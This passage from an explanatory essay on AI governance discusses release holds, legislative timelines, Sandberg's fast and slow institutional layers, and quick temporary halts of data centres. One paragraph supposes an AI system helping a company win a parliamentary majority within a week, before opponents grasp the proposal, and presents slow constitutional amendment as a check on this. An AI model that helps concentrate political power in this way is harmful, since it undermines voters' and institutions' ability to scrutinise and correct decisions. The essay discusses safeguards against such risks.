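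Holding back releases is also the weaker safeguard, because a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Extra time helps institutions only if they use it to prepare. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that businesses would benefit from a slowdown because few have redesigned their work around the AI they already have. It cites research that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. A regulator could also benefit by hiring experts and practising its response. But if it spent the extra time waiting for clearer evidence, it might be no better prepared.

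Any law on the pace of AI also has to pass a legislature. If the new Congress took up Amodei's proposal in January 2027 and needed as long as the EU did for its AI Act, the law would come into force in April 2030. Some rules could come sooner from the states, which Amodei wants to remain free to set stricter ones.

### When slowness protects people

Some institutions are slow on purpose. Sandberg describes societies as having layers that change at different speeds, from constitutions, the slowest, through laws, policies and social norms to fashions, the fastest. The slow layers give people time to observe the fast ones and correct them. If a fast layer changes too quickly for people to do this, control breaks down. He suggests this contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators didn't understand the new financial products.

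Slow procedures also make it harder for a fast planner to turn a brief advantage into a permanent one. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. Suppose an AI system helped a company win over a majority of members within a week, before its opponents understood the proposal. The company would still have to keep that majority through an election, while journalists examined the plan and voters had a chance to remove its supporters.

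Sandberg also notes that people will probably have better information later, and that an irreversible decision made today can't take advantage of it. But he adds that waiting can be worse when the present situation is dangerous. A constitution that is slow to amend protects bad rules as well as good ones, and it doesn't stop attacks that require no one's approval.

Institutions can allow for both dangers by making temporary halts quick and permanent rule changes slow. For example, a government could let one duty officer halt a data centre's work for 48 hours, require a panel's approval to extend the halt to 30 days, and leave any permanent ban to the legislature. The officer could act within minutes on incomplete evidence, because a mistaken halt would last two days at most. But if the panel can renew the halt as often as it likes, the data centre could stay closed for years without a vote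 in the legislature.
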